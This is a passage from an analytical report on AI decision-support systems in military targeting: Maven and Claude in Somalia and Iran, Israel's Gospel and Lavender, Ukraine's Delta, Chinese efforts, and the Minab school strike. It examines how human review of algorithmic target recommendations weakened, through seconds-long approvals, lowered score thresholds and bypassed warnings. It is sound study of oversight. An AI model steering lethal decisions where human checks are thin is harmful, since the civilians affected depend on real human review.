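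Later versions of the claim leave out these conditions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 soldiers in 2022 "accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel" in 2003, which sounds like a result from operations. Maven could have saved far less labor and still been a great success. If the true ratio were ten to one, a headquarters could do the same work with a tenth of the people, but it would have fewer people to notice a wrong target.

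The Army wants to go further, to what Woodcock and Dorsey describe as 1,000 targets an hour. Probasco's wording is 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. The goal therefore doesn't imply 1,000 strikes an hour, but it is still very fast. If all 20 people made decisions at the same time, each decision would take 72 seconds. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the goal as helping a single commander, who would have 3.6 seconds per decision. A commander could work at that speed only by approving targets in batches or letting the software dismiss most of them.

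### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia is one of the few places where strikes can be compared before and after Maven's algorithms arrived. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007, and Shabibi used its records to compare the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

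| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi finds no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that AI increased the harm. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

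Most of the extra deaths came from more frequent strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths and the higher toll per strike for about 19. The higher toll may be partly due to chance. The shares in the table imply that about 9 strikes harmed civilians in the first period and about 32 in the second. Even if the risk per strike had not changed, a gap between the shares at least this large would appear about one time in four.

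A change in American rules could explain both parts. Before 2017, a strike in Somalia required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. That policy change is the clearest transfer of authority in Maven's history.

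The timing also suggests that the rules affected the number of strikes more than the software did. Airwars counted 29 strikes in 2017, then a record, compared with 14 a year under President Obama, and most of 2017 had passed before the algorithms arrived. The number of strikes later fell while Maven was spreading through the armed forces. According to Common Dreams, the United States launched 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019 but only 51 in the four years of Joe Biden's presidency, or about 13 a year. Under Trump, it launched at least 104 in the first eleven months of 2026 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). If the software had been the main cause of the strikes, they should not have become so rare under Biden.

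The harm done by the software could still have depended on the targeting rules, and so differed from one president to another. Suppose software doubles the number of suspicious vehicles that analysts find. Under a rule of near certainty, most of the extra vehicles would not qualify as targets, but under a looser rule more of them would.

The study also tested an early version of the technology, whose algorithms reached Somalia before Palantir joined the project. Bot Mutiny reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions. They may have done better in Somalia, because developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. In response to the study, Palantir said that Maven's technology is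 critical to protecting civilians.

Repeating the comparison with today's version would be difficult. The military and Airwars already disagreed widely about the number of deaths. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, while Airwars thought the number of deaths might be up to 6,800 percent higher, or about 138. In 2025 the command stopped publishing its casualty estimates.

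### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. According to Klare, the White House count included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defense targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that striking so many targets so quickly without AI would have been "impossible, or almost impossible".

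Maven had suggested targets while the staff were still planning the attack, so officers could have reviewed many of them days or weeks before it began. The first day's figure therefore does not mean that officers had 86 seconds to consider each target. Reviewing new targets during the war was probably harder, because Maven could turn damage reports into a fresh target list within minutes.

Admiral Brad Cooper said on 11 March, in the middle of the campaign, that humans would always make the final decisions. He also said that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House feared that approval could become "a mere formality" if people relied on the machine. Both could be right about the same command, because a person who approves the machine's recommendations without scrutiny still makes the final decision.

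### What Claude did

Press accounts disagree about how much Claude contributed. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, which summarizes the Washington Post's reporting, says that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets during planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* says that Claude helped generate around 1,000 targets on the first day, though this may confuse the number of suggestions with that of strikes. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets of a chosen type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, in order of strategic importance.

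Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an essay by a former Navy intelligence officer, gives Claude a smaller role. In this account, Maven's other algorithms find potential targets in satellite images and other intelligence, and Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. Claude would then direct planners' attention, but they would decide what counts as a target.

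The public evidence does not settle the matter. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cited two sources for Claude's use, but the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using the model. Anthropic may not know either, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike on a school in Minab, according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026).

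The difference affects how easily analysts can catch mistakes. An analyst can check whether computer vision has correctly outlined a truck by looking at the image, but if a language model calls a building important after combining forty reports, the analyst has to go back to the reports. The two accounts differ less than they seem to on de facto delegation, however. For example, if Maven's other algorithms found 1,000 sites, Claude only ranked them, and planners had time to examine 300, Claude's ranking would largely determine which 700 nobody examined.

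### Strike counts and strategy

The military argues that Maven makes targeting faster and requires fewer people. According to Klare, officials believe that choosing new targets quickly lets American forces disable Iranian units and keep Iran from rebuilding them. Stanley told the September conference that Maven produced "magic on the battlefield". A smaller targeting staff also frees people for other work.

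Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, criticizes the campaign in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), saying that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade.

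Feldstein's objection suggests another way commanders could lose control, even if officers check every target carefully. Under American doctrine, the commander sets objectives before anyone picks targets. If leaders come to judge a campaign by the number of strikes, they have an incentive to keep attacking whatever the software can find, and the list of available targets begins to determine the objectives.

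But leaders made this mistake long before Maven. O'Connor compares Cooper's problem with remarks by General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and by Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan. Software probably adds to the temptation by making targets easy to produce. It is slightly reassuring that the list ran out, because a staff that cared only about the count could have lowered its standards and found more targets.

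Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, and that those debating whether people or machines decide overlook it. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing methods can make the same errors faster. He adds that militaries rarely ask developers for features that would prevent such harm.

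### From targets to the air plan

Maven could next be extended to planning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose using similar software to plan air operations and the supply of ammunition to artillery units. Maven already holds the list of future artillery targets. If it also tracked ammunition stocks, trucks and roads, it could keep a draft supply order up to date for a commander to review and send.

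The air plan is more ambitious. Planners must assign each target a weapon, an aircraft and a crew, and then arrange tankers, escorts and radio frequencies. A late change can upset the whole plan. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two researchers saw this frustrate General Tommy Franks, who had to wait three or four days to hit targets that had suddenly become urgent.

The researchers see the greatest potential in scheduling. Assigning aircraft to targets now takes 12 to 18 hours, but it resembles a problem that delivery companies solve every day with algorithms. Software could produce a schedule in minutes, leaving planners a few hours to review and revise it. The software could then almost automatically write the Air Tasking Order, which tells each crew where to fly and when to refuel.

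The main obstacle is access to data. The software might find two aircraft and two pilots for a mission but be unable to check whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile, because that information is in the squadron's own files.

A scheduling program can influence what a force attacks without proposing any targets. Suppose a commander has approved more targets than tomorrow's aircraft can reach. The most important is a bunker that needs four aircraft, while four warehouses further down the list need one each. A program that maximizes the number of targets hit will send the aircraft to the warehouses and leave the bunker for another day. Its formula thus determines the order in which the approved targets are attacked. A planner could easily correct this if the screen showed what the schedule had left out and why.

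Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are unusually open about changing who has authority. They write that faster processes rarely improve operations much unless a military also adapts its decision roles and human oversight, and they count "changes in decision authorities" among the real benefits of such software. An explicit change would be easier to examine than a gradual one, because someone would have to write down who decides what. It might also give the software's users more authority than a cautious military would have chosen at the start.

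### Maven against the four tests

The first test is whether officers reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones, and the best evidence comes from the exercises. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms when accuracy fell, so they were not deferring blindly. But they had engineers beside them and were shooting at practice targets, so mistakes may have been easier to see than in Iran. The public record from the war does not show how often officers rejected recommendations.

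The second test is whether reviewers have enough time and independent information to reject a nomination. The strike counts are weaker evidence of rushed review than they appear. The twenty reviewers in the earlier stylised example, working 12-hour shifts, could spend about 42 minutes on each of 340 targets a day. The real figure depends on how many reviewers Central Command had and how many nominations they refused. Feldstein calls the time for review "exceedingly small", and Defense One (2026) warns that the push for speed threatens to overwhelm planners' ability to validate data, but neither gives a measured time.

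The lack of independent information is more worrying than the lack of time. Stanley praised Maven for replacing "eight or nine systems" with one display. That saves time and prevents copying errors, but an officer using the separate systems could notice when two of them showed conflicting information. Officers caught the false nuclear alarm of 1979 because some sensor data reached them without passing through the faulty computers. Maven could preserve such a check if it kept the original images and reports easy to access and users opened them.

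The third test is whether a command could still do the work if the system failed. The evidence that American commands depend on Maven is fairly strong. Moore said in 2024 that it had become "exceptionally critical to our function", quoted in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Hours before the attack on Iran, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use, but Central Command used it anyway. Removing Claude would take months, according to *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). The Pentagon soon recruited other AI companies, so it may be able to replace one model with another. Replacing Maven would be much harder, especially once a generation of officers has learned targeting on it.

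The fourth test is who sets the cut-offs. Maven's users can choose which algorithms to run, and soldiers helped developers revise the system every 90 days. This gave them more influence than a headquarters that accepts a contractor's default settings. But the published accounts leave out who sets the confidence level below which a possible target never appears on the screen, and who defines "strategic importance" when the software ranks targets. American doctrine assigns the judgment of strategic importance to the commander.

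## Decision support in the Israeli, Ukrainian and Chinese forces

It is not publicly known who sets Maven's cut-offs, but Israeli officers have described how their army set its own in Gaza, including days when it lowered them because it was short of targets. Most of these officers spoke anonymously, and the army denies much of what they said. Evidence on Ukraine comes mainly from its own government, which is proud of its software and is now offering it to allies. Evidence on China comes from procurement notices and military journals, with hardly any accounts from people who have used the systems.

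### Gospel and Lavender

About two days into the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel's chief of staff told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why they had not hit 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army had not approved that many. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) takes this exchange from an Israeli newspaper. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

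The approved targets came from a "target bank" that analysts had built over years. The Washington Post, which in 2024 interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, reports that analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. When the bank ran low, the army used software to refill it.

The Gospel marks buildings and other structures that the army believes militants use. Its algorithms search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels or rocket launchers. One scanned thousands of satellite images for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

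Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers trained it on data about known members of the two groups. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often can raise a person's score. Officers choose the score above which a person counts as a suspected militant.

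An analyst can check a photograph for a rocket launcher, but it is harder to check whether a person belongs to Hamas. One officer asked whether someone who helps Hamas without drawing a salary counts as a member, and whether someone who left years ago does. The people Lavender wrongly flagged included police officers, civil defense workers, relatives of militants and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

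### Twenty seconds or five hours

The best-known account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found the software right 90 percent of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

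One senior officer, "B.", spent about 20 seconds on each person. The only check was whether the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women. This check could not catch a man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Two of the officers said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. For a few senior commanders, the figure was more than 100.

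An error rate of 10 percent on 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. This is not a count of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and the total kept changing. It is also unclear what the sample measured, since Abraham describes it in one place as affiliation with Hamas and in another as membership of its military wing. A payroll clerk in a Hamas ministry would be correctly marked under the first definition but not the second.

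The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. The IDF said that it uses no AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that every strike requires its own assessment of military advantage and harm to civilians. But in a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of an Israeli military AI center described a system that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. The officer said the system had helped find Hamas missile commanders in 2021.

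The Post later reported that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites that article when it calls the story of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". The article only partly supports this. It also reports that the army cut the number of human sources required for a Lavender prediction from two to one, that poorly trained soldiers sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and that at times the only requirement was that the target be male. One person familiar with the work said that halving the work was acceptable in a war, but that it was sometimes cut entirely.

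*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, explains how both accounts could be true. Some officers confirmed that a man was a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in the armed wing. Three officers said that in other units an entry in Lavender was enough. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The three investigations may share some anonymous sources, so they are not fully independent. Still, they make it likely that some units carried out very brief reviews early in the war, and unlikely that every unit did.

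The army probably had time for longer reviews. The Post describes a "target factory" of about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If each worked a 12-hour shift, they put in 3,600 hours a day, or more than eight hours for each of the roughly 430 targets the army was attacking daily. Most of that time must have gone to other tasks and to candidates that nobody attacked, but even a tenth of it would have allowed 50 minutes per target. One of Abraham's sources explained the choice to keep reviews short by saying that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time.

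### The software and the commanders' rules

At 1 p.m. on 7 October, hours after the attack began, Israel's military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Kingsley reports that in earlier wars, officers could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths and only rarely ten or more. The next day, another order limited the total number of civilians endangered by strikes to 500 a day. Commanders removed that limit two days later.

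People therefore made the largest change openly and in writing, about two weeks before the army approved Lavender's lists for general use. The table separates their decisions from the software's work.

| Question | What software did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a militant? | Scored nearly everyone in Gaza | Which people to use as training examples, and the score that made someone a target |
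| Where to attack? | Alerted officers when a marked person came home | To bomb people in their homes, usually at night |
| How many civilians are inside? | Estimated this from phone signals | How many deaths were acceptable |
| Which bomb? | No role in these accounts | To use cheap unguided bombs on junior militants |

Neither Lavender nor the new rules alone would have produced the same campaign. Under the old rules, Lavender would have generated a long list of people whom the army could rarely attack at home, because it reserved such strikes for senior commanders. Without Lavender, the new rules would have allowed attacks on junior fighters, but officers could not have identified them because, according to B., Israel had not routinely tracked them.

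Officers also relied on software to apply the limit on civilian deaths. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared the number of working phones in each with the number before the war. Officers then usually assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. In one campaign that the Post describes, a program showed a green light if the estimated occupancy was 25 percent or less, and a commander then decided whether to bomb. If a building had 40 residents before the war, an estimate of 25 percent would lead the officer to expect ten people inside, well under the limit of 20. But if displaced relatives had moved in and 40 people were there, the strike would break the limit without anyone knowing.

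Such errors were likely because phones lose power, small children don't carry them and people crowd together in wartime. American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model from November 2023 onward. Eleven Israeli officers told the Times that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead, so nobody could measure how far off the estimates were.

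### Whether a threshold counts as control

The head of the AI center said in the 2023 lecture that his officers "determine the threshold" and that people make the decisions. There is a good case for this, because a threshold lets a commander settle thousands of similar cases at once, perhaps more calmly than an officer under pressure would settle each one. Captains of Aegis ships do something similar when they write identification rules in harbor. B. defended Lavender on these grounds, trusting a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

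Commanders control the result only if they know how many mistakes a given threshold will produce. The sample of several hundred was a serious attempt to find out, but an average can hide a higher error rate among the last people added to a list. Suppose that 5 percent of the 20,000 people with the highest scores are marked by mistake, and 16 percent of the next 17,000. A test of the whole list would find an error rate of about 10 percent, but a commander who lowers the threshold to add the second group accepts a rate of 16 percent among the people added.

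The threshold also has to stay where the commander set it. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept shouting for more. When the definition of a Hamas operative widened, the software began to flag police officers and civil defense workers. Because the number of attacks had fallen, another officer added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked when targets came home, without asking anyone. The officer later considered this a serious decision for someone at that level. Some of the commanders' authority passed to junior officers as well as to the software.

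Finally, someone has to be able to refuse a particular case. In B.'s account, an officer could still stop a strike because too many civilians were in the house, but had no practical way to find out whether the target was a militant. A threshold had replaced human judgment about identity, leaving only a limited judgment about harm to bystanders. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, states the objection to such a system in its title.

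The argument resumed in September 2026, when Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, presented a film of testimony from people responsible for the strikes. Its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, an opinion article for Israel National News, replied that the film presents part of the targeting chain as the whole. Grobman wrote that intelligence and estimates of civilian harm were inputs into decisions, not the decisions themselves. Grobman fairly warns against treating one officer's job as the entire procedure, but an input can settle a decision if nobody later in the chain questions it, and senior commanders often lacked the information to do so. The Post reports that their briefings did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source.

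By October 2023, 60 percent of the staff of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. The unit had cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders who resisted AI. Junior analysts had once been free to take a warning past their immediate bosses to senior commanders, but some former officers told the Post that this had become less common. Two of them blamed the focus on technology for Israel's failure to foresee the Hamas attack. They may have been acting on old grievances, but the staffing changes are consistent with the earlier concern that a command can lose the people who would notice a machine's mistakes.

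### Delta and Ukraine's shortage of soldiers

Ukraine's Delta system grew out of software that volunteers built for the army after Russia's first invasion in 2014. If a drone crew films a Russian howitzer in a line of trees, the video streams into a module called Vezha, or "Tower", where analysts watch it and mark the gun on a digital map. The map also shows reports from sensors, satellites and informants, and other units can open it on a laptop or tablet. Staff give the target to a unit with a drone or gun in range, and another module, Mission Control, records the mission. Mission Control held records of more than 3 million strike missions by October 2026, according to a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Україна's *Зростання в 9 разів*.

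The clearest automation is in recognizing objects in drone footage. UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet, says in *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* that the software can detect Russian equipment in 2.2 seconds. That figure doesn't measure how well the software distinguishes real equipment from decoys. Officials also want AI to predict Russian drone attacks. 24 Канал's *Україна залучить ШІ до прогнозування ударів російських дронів* described this in October 2026 as a planned capability that might become part of Delta.

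Choosing what to do about a target is less clearly automated. *What is Human in Judgment?* lists the Ukrainian systems Delta, Kropyva and GIS Arta as sources of algorithmic recommendations. GIS Arta, which journalists have compared to a taxi app, matches a target with a suitable gun nearby. Public accounts do not show how often officers change these matches. Ukraine has therefore gone furthest in automating the first two functions on the four-part scale, acquiring and analyzing information, while people seem to do most of the third, choosing what to do.

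Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and far more drone video than its analysts can watch, which pushes it to automate further. Software has to select which footage the analysts see, so their control depends on what the software misses. They can't easily judge that, because they don't see the footage it leaves out.

Working radio links are also in short supply. Russian jamming often cuts the connection between a drone and its pilot shortly before impact, so developers have built drones that lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and finish the flight alone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) lists a company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google,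 among the main firms bringing AI to the Ukrainian front.

For command, the important effect is to change the last moment when a person can call off a strike. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers its final 500 meters in 18 seconds. If the link fails at that distance, the pilot cannot call off the strike if a civilian car appears in those 18 seconds. Jamming can also cut off a forward unit from its headquarters, leaving its crews to act on earlier instructions. These instructions are like a threshold because a commander sets them before knowing the particular case.

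Ukraine also uses rewards to influence which targets its drone crews attack. The BBC reported in 2025 that drone units upload video of their strikes and earn points that they can exchange for new equipment, with the number of points depending on the type of target. Officials can change the point values when they want crews to attack different targets. This way of setting priorities is open and reversible, but a unit short of drones has a reason to prefer the target that earns the most points over the one that matters most on its own part of the front.

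Ukraine and Germany signed a letter of intent in November 2026 that will let German forces use and adapt Delta (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA*, 2026). Allison (2026), in *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*, reports that other countries are waiting for it and that the first will receive it in 2027. Germany will not get Ukraine's combat data, which would best show how often the software has been wrong, so it will need to build up its own record through exercises.

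### China's inexperienced commanders

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has not fought a major war since 1979. For about a decade its newspapers have criticized officers for "five incapables": some cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Chinese strategists have written about AI as a way to make up for such weaknesses. Elsa Kania, an American researcher who studied their writings in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), thought the PLA might come to trust software more than its own personnel.

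In 2024 the South China Morning Post described an "AI commander" at a college of China's National Defence University. It plays the supreme commander in large computer wargames, partly because the PLA has too few senior officers available to take part. The researchers confined it to the laboratory. Used this way, it could give staff officers practice they would otherwise lack, rather than replace them.

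In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University found 343 Chinese military AI contracts among public procurement notices from 2020. Only a small share concerned command and control, and autonomous vehicles were the largest group. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that mentioned the language model DeepSeek. It also quoted researchers at Xi'an Technological University, who said their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. A commander could not review every scenario at that speed and would see only the few that the software selected.

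Procurement notices and research papers are weak evidence of what happens in a Chinese headquarters. Secret purchases do not appear in public notices, a tender does not prove that the product worked, and researchers have reasons to exaggerate. *What is Human in Judgment?* says only that China, like the United States and Russia, is experimenting with decision-support systems in its command structures. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese military writers in 2024 and found worries about poor data and unreliable AI.

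An officer who relies on software to compensate for inexperience will struggle to notice when it is wrong. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists far more than experienced ones, and Patriot's crews could not supervise a system they did not understand. But an inexperienced commander may make a worse plan without software, as human planners often did in the US Air Force's trial of September 2025. Software could therefore improve a Chinese commander's decisions while reducing the commander's real authority over them.

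### Who can refuse

All three forces turned to software because Israel lacked approved targets, Ukraine lacked soldiers and reliable radio links, and China lacked experienced commanders. Such shortages make it hard to spare people to check the software's work.

| | Who sets the thresholds | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Intelligence officers, under pressure from above for more targets, according to testimony; the army denies using such a system | Analysts and commanders on paper; in some units, reviewers checked little besides sex and expected civilian deaths |
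| Ukraine | Unclear for image recognition; officials set the value of each type of target | Staff and drone crews, until a link fails or a drone locks on |
| China | Unknown | Formally the commander, together with the unit's Communist Party committee |

In Ukraine, many small crews can each refuse a recommendation, and they can often see the target themselves. Their mistakes will differ between crews. Israel concentrated more power in one score, so a change of a few points could add thousands of people to the list in a day. Chinese officers share command with political commissars. A system that lets headquarters watch every unit could make it harder for a junior officer to go against the system's advice, and could give a capable senior commander more control than before.

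Israel is the only one of the three where people who used the software have described in detail how the checks weakened. Its checks were not necessarily the weakest, since Chinese officers have had no comparable chance to speak. Ukraine may be best able to measure how well such checks work. If Delta's mission records include the targets that crews declined as well as those they struck, Ukrainian commanders could calculate whether people reject the software's mistakes more often than its correct results.

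## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Most of the dead were children. The Israeli officers who spoke about Lavender described habits that spread through a campaign, whereas Minab was a single mistake. Journalists have traced its origins back more than ten years, but they disagree about how much software contributed to it.

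### The attack and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes how teachers in Minab then called parents to come and get their children. The provincial governor said the missiles struck around 10:45, but a teacher who survived said the first one hit at about 11:16. Airwars (2026), which collected the witness accounts, counts at least two missiles, while Iran's education ministry counted three attacks. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and The New York Times (2026) notes that only the United States uses Tomahawks in this war.

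Sources report different death tolls. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the figures from a United Nations fact-finding mission.

| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 168, or 182 in another version | 168 in the higher version |
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
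| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| United Nations mission | 157 | 123 |

The lower figures are probably more accurate. The explosions tore many bodies apart, so early counts were unreliable, while later counts are based on names and DNA tests. The prosecutor also lowered the number even though Iran has used the higher one as a symbol, naming its negotiating team "Minab 168". The United Nations mission and Airwars give the same minimum, but they may have relied on some of the same lists.

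An officer from outside US Central Command investigated the strike and submitted findings in April. Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Central Command still held the findings in July. An American official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not published the findings by late November. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Because the findings on the Minab strike were not public, most of what follows comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own agencies.

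### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) examined satellite images showing a wall between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. The New York Times also found that the watchtowers were gone, someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt, and the walls were now blue and pink.

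An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation, summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst recorded them in a digital tool not connected to the official target database. An American official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people who develop targets never learned this. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

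Routine reviews should have caught the mistake anyway. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the database, who said that the rules require staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. On that schedule, the site was due for two or three reviews between 2016 and 2026. The analyst said that many records went years without a review. But Kaine (2026), a letter from a Democratic senator to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, states that the school "continued to be revalidated", and the Los Angeles Times also found that staff had reviewed the building several times.

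If those reviews took place, the reviewers renewed the label without establishing that the building had become a school. Old photographs only partly explain this. The Decoder reports that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, and the wall, the entrances and the play area were all there by then.

The DIA passed the site to Central Command labelled as a military target, and officers there produced the coordinates. They were supposed to check old data against newer imagery. According to Common Dreams, CNN's sources said that senior officers had received warnings that the intelligence on Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were built into the software staff use to develop targets. Two of the sources said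 that commanders bypassed them for "expediency" because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war.

Hegseth had also sharply cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up in 2022 at the direction of Congress. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended the center's work on updating the no-strike lists, which were already out of date. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg found that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the school site before the attack.

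Somebody then approved the target, along with hundreds of others. A three-star commander usually approves targets, but it is not publicly known who approved this one. The Washington Post's sources gave different accounts of what the military thought it was bombing. One said that the target list showed the building as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot in the same area. It is unclear whether Central Command asked outside agencies to vet the site, which is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

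### Old data, human error and Maven

In March, officials blamed people rather than AI for the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quoted former officers and others familiar with the campaign, who said that planners had probably chosen this fixed site from a list compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search would have turned up the school. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

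People involved in the internal review later gave Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis. According to EconoTimes's summary, the old records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, the Maven Smart System then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. In October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision.

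These accounts can all be true. If Maven used the outdated entry to rank the site for attack, an officer took the ranking as a sign that the target was valid, and a commander approved the strike, then the error began with people and old data, software passed it on, and a human made the final decision. The March officials and Bloomberg's sources seem to differ over how the school reached the strike list, but they could both be right if Maven selected it from the older list. The March officials also spoke before the investigator had submitted any findings. Albergotti's headline is wrong to say "not AI" if even one officer skipped a check because Maven had recommended the site.

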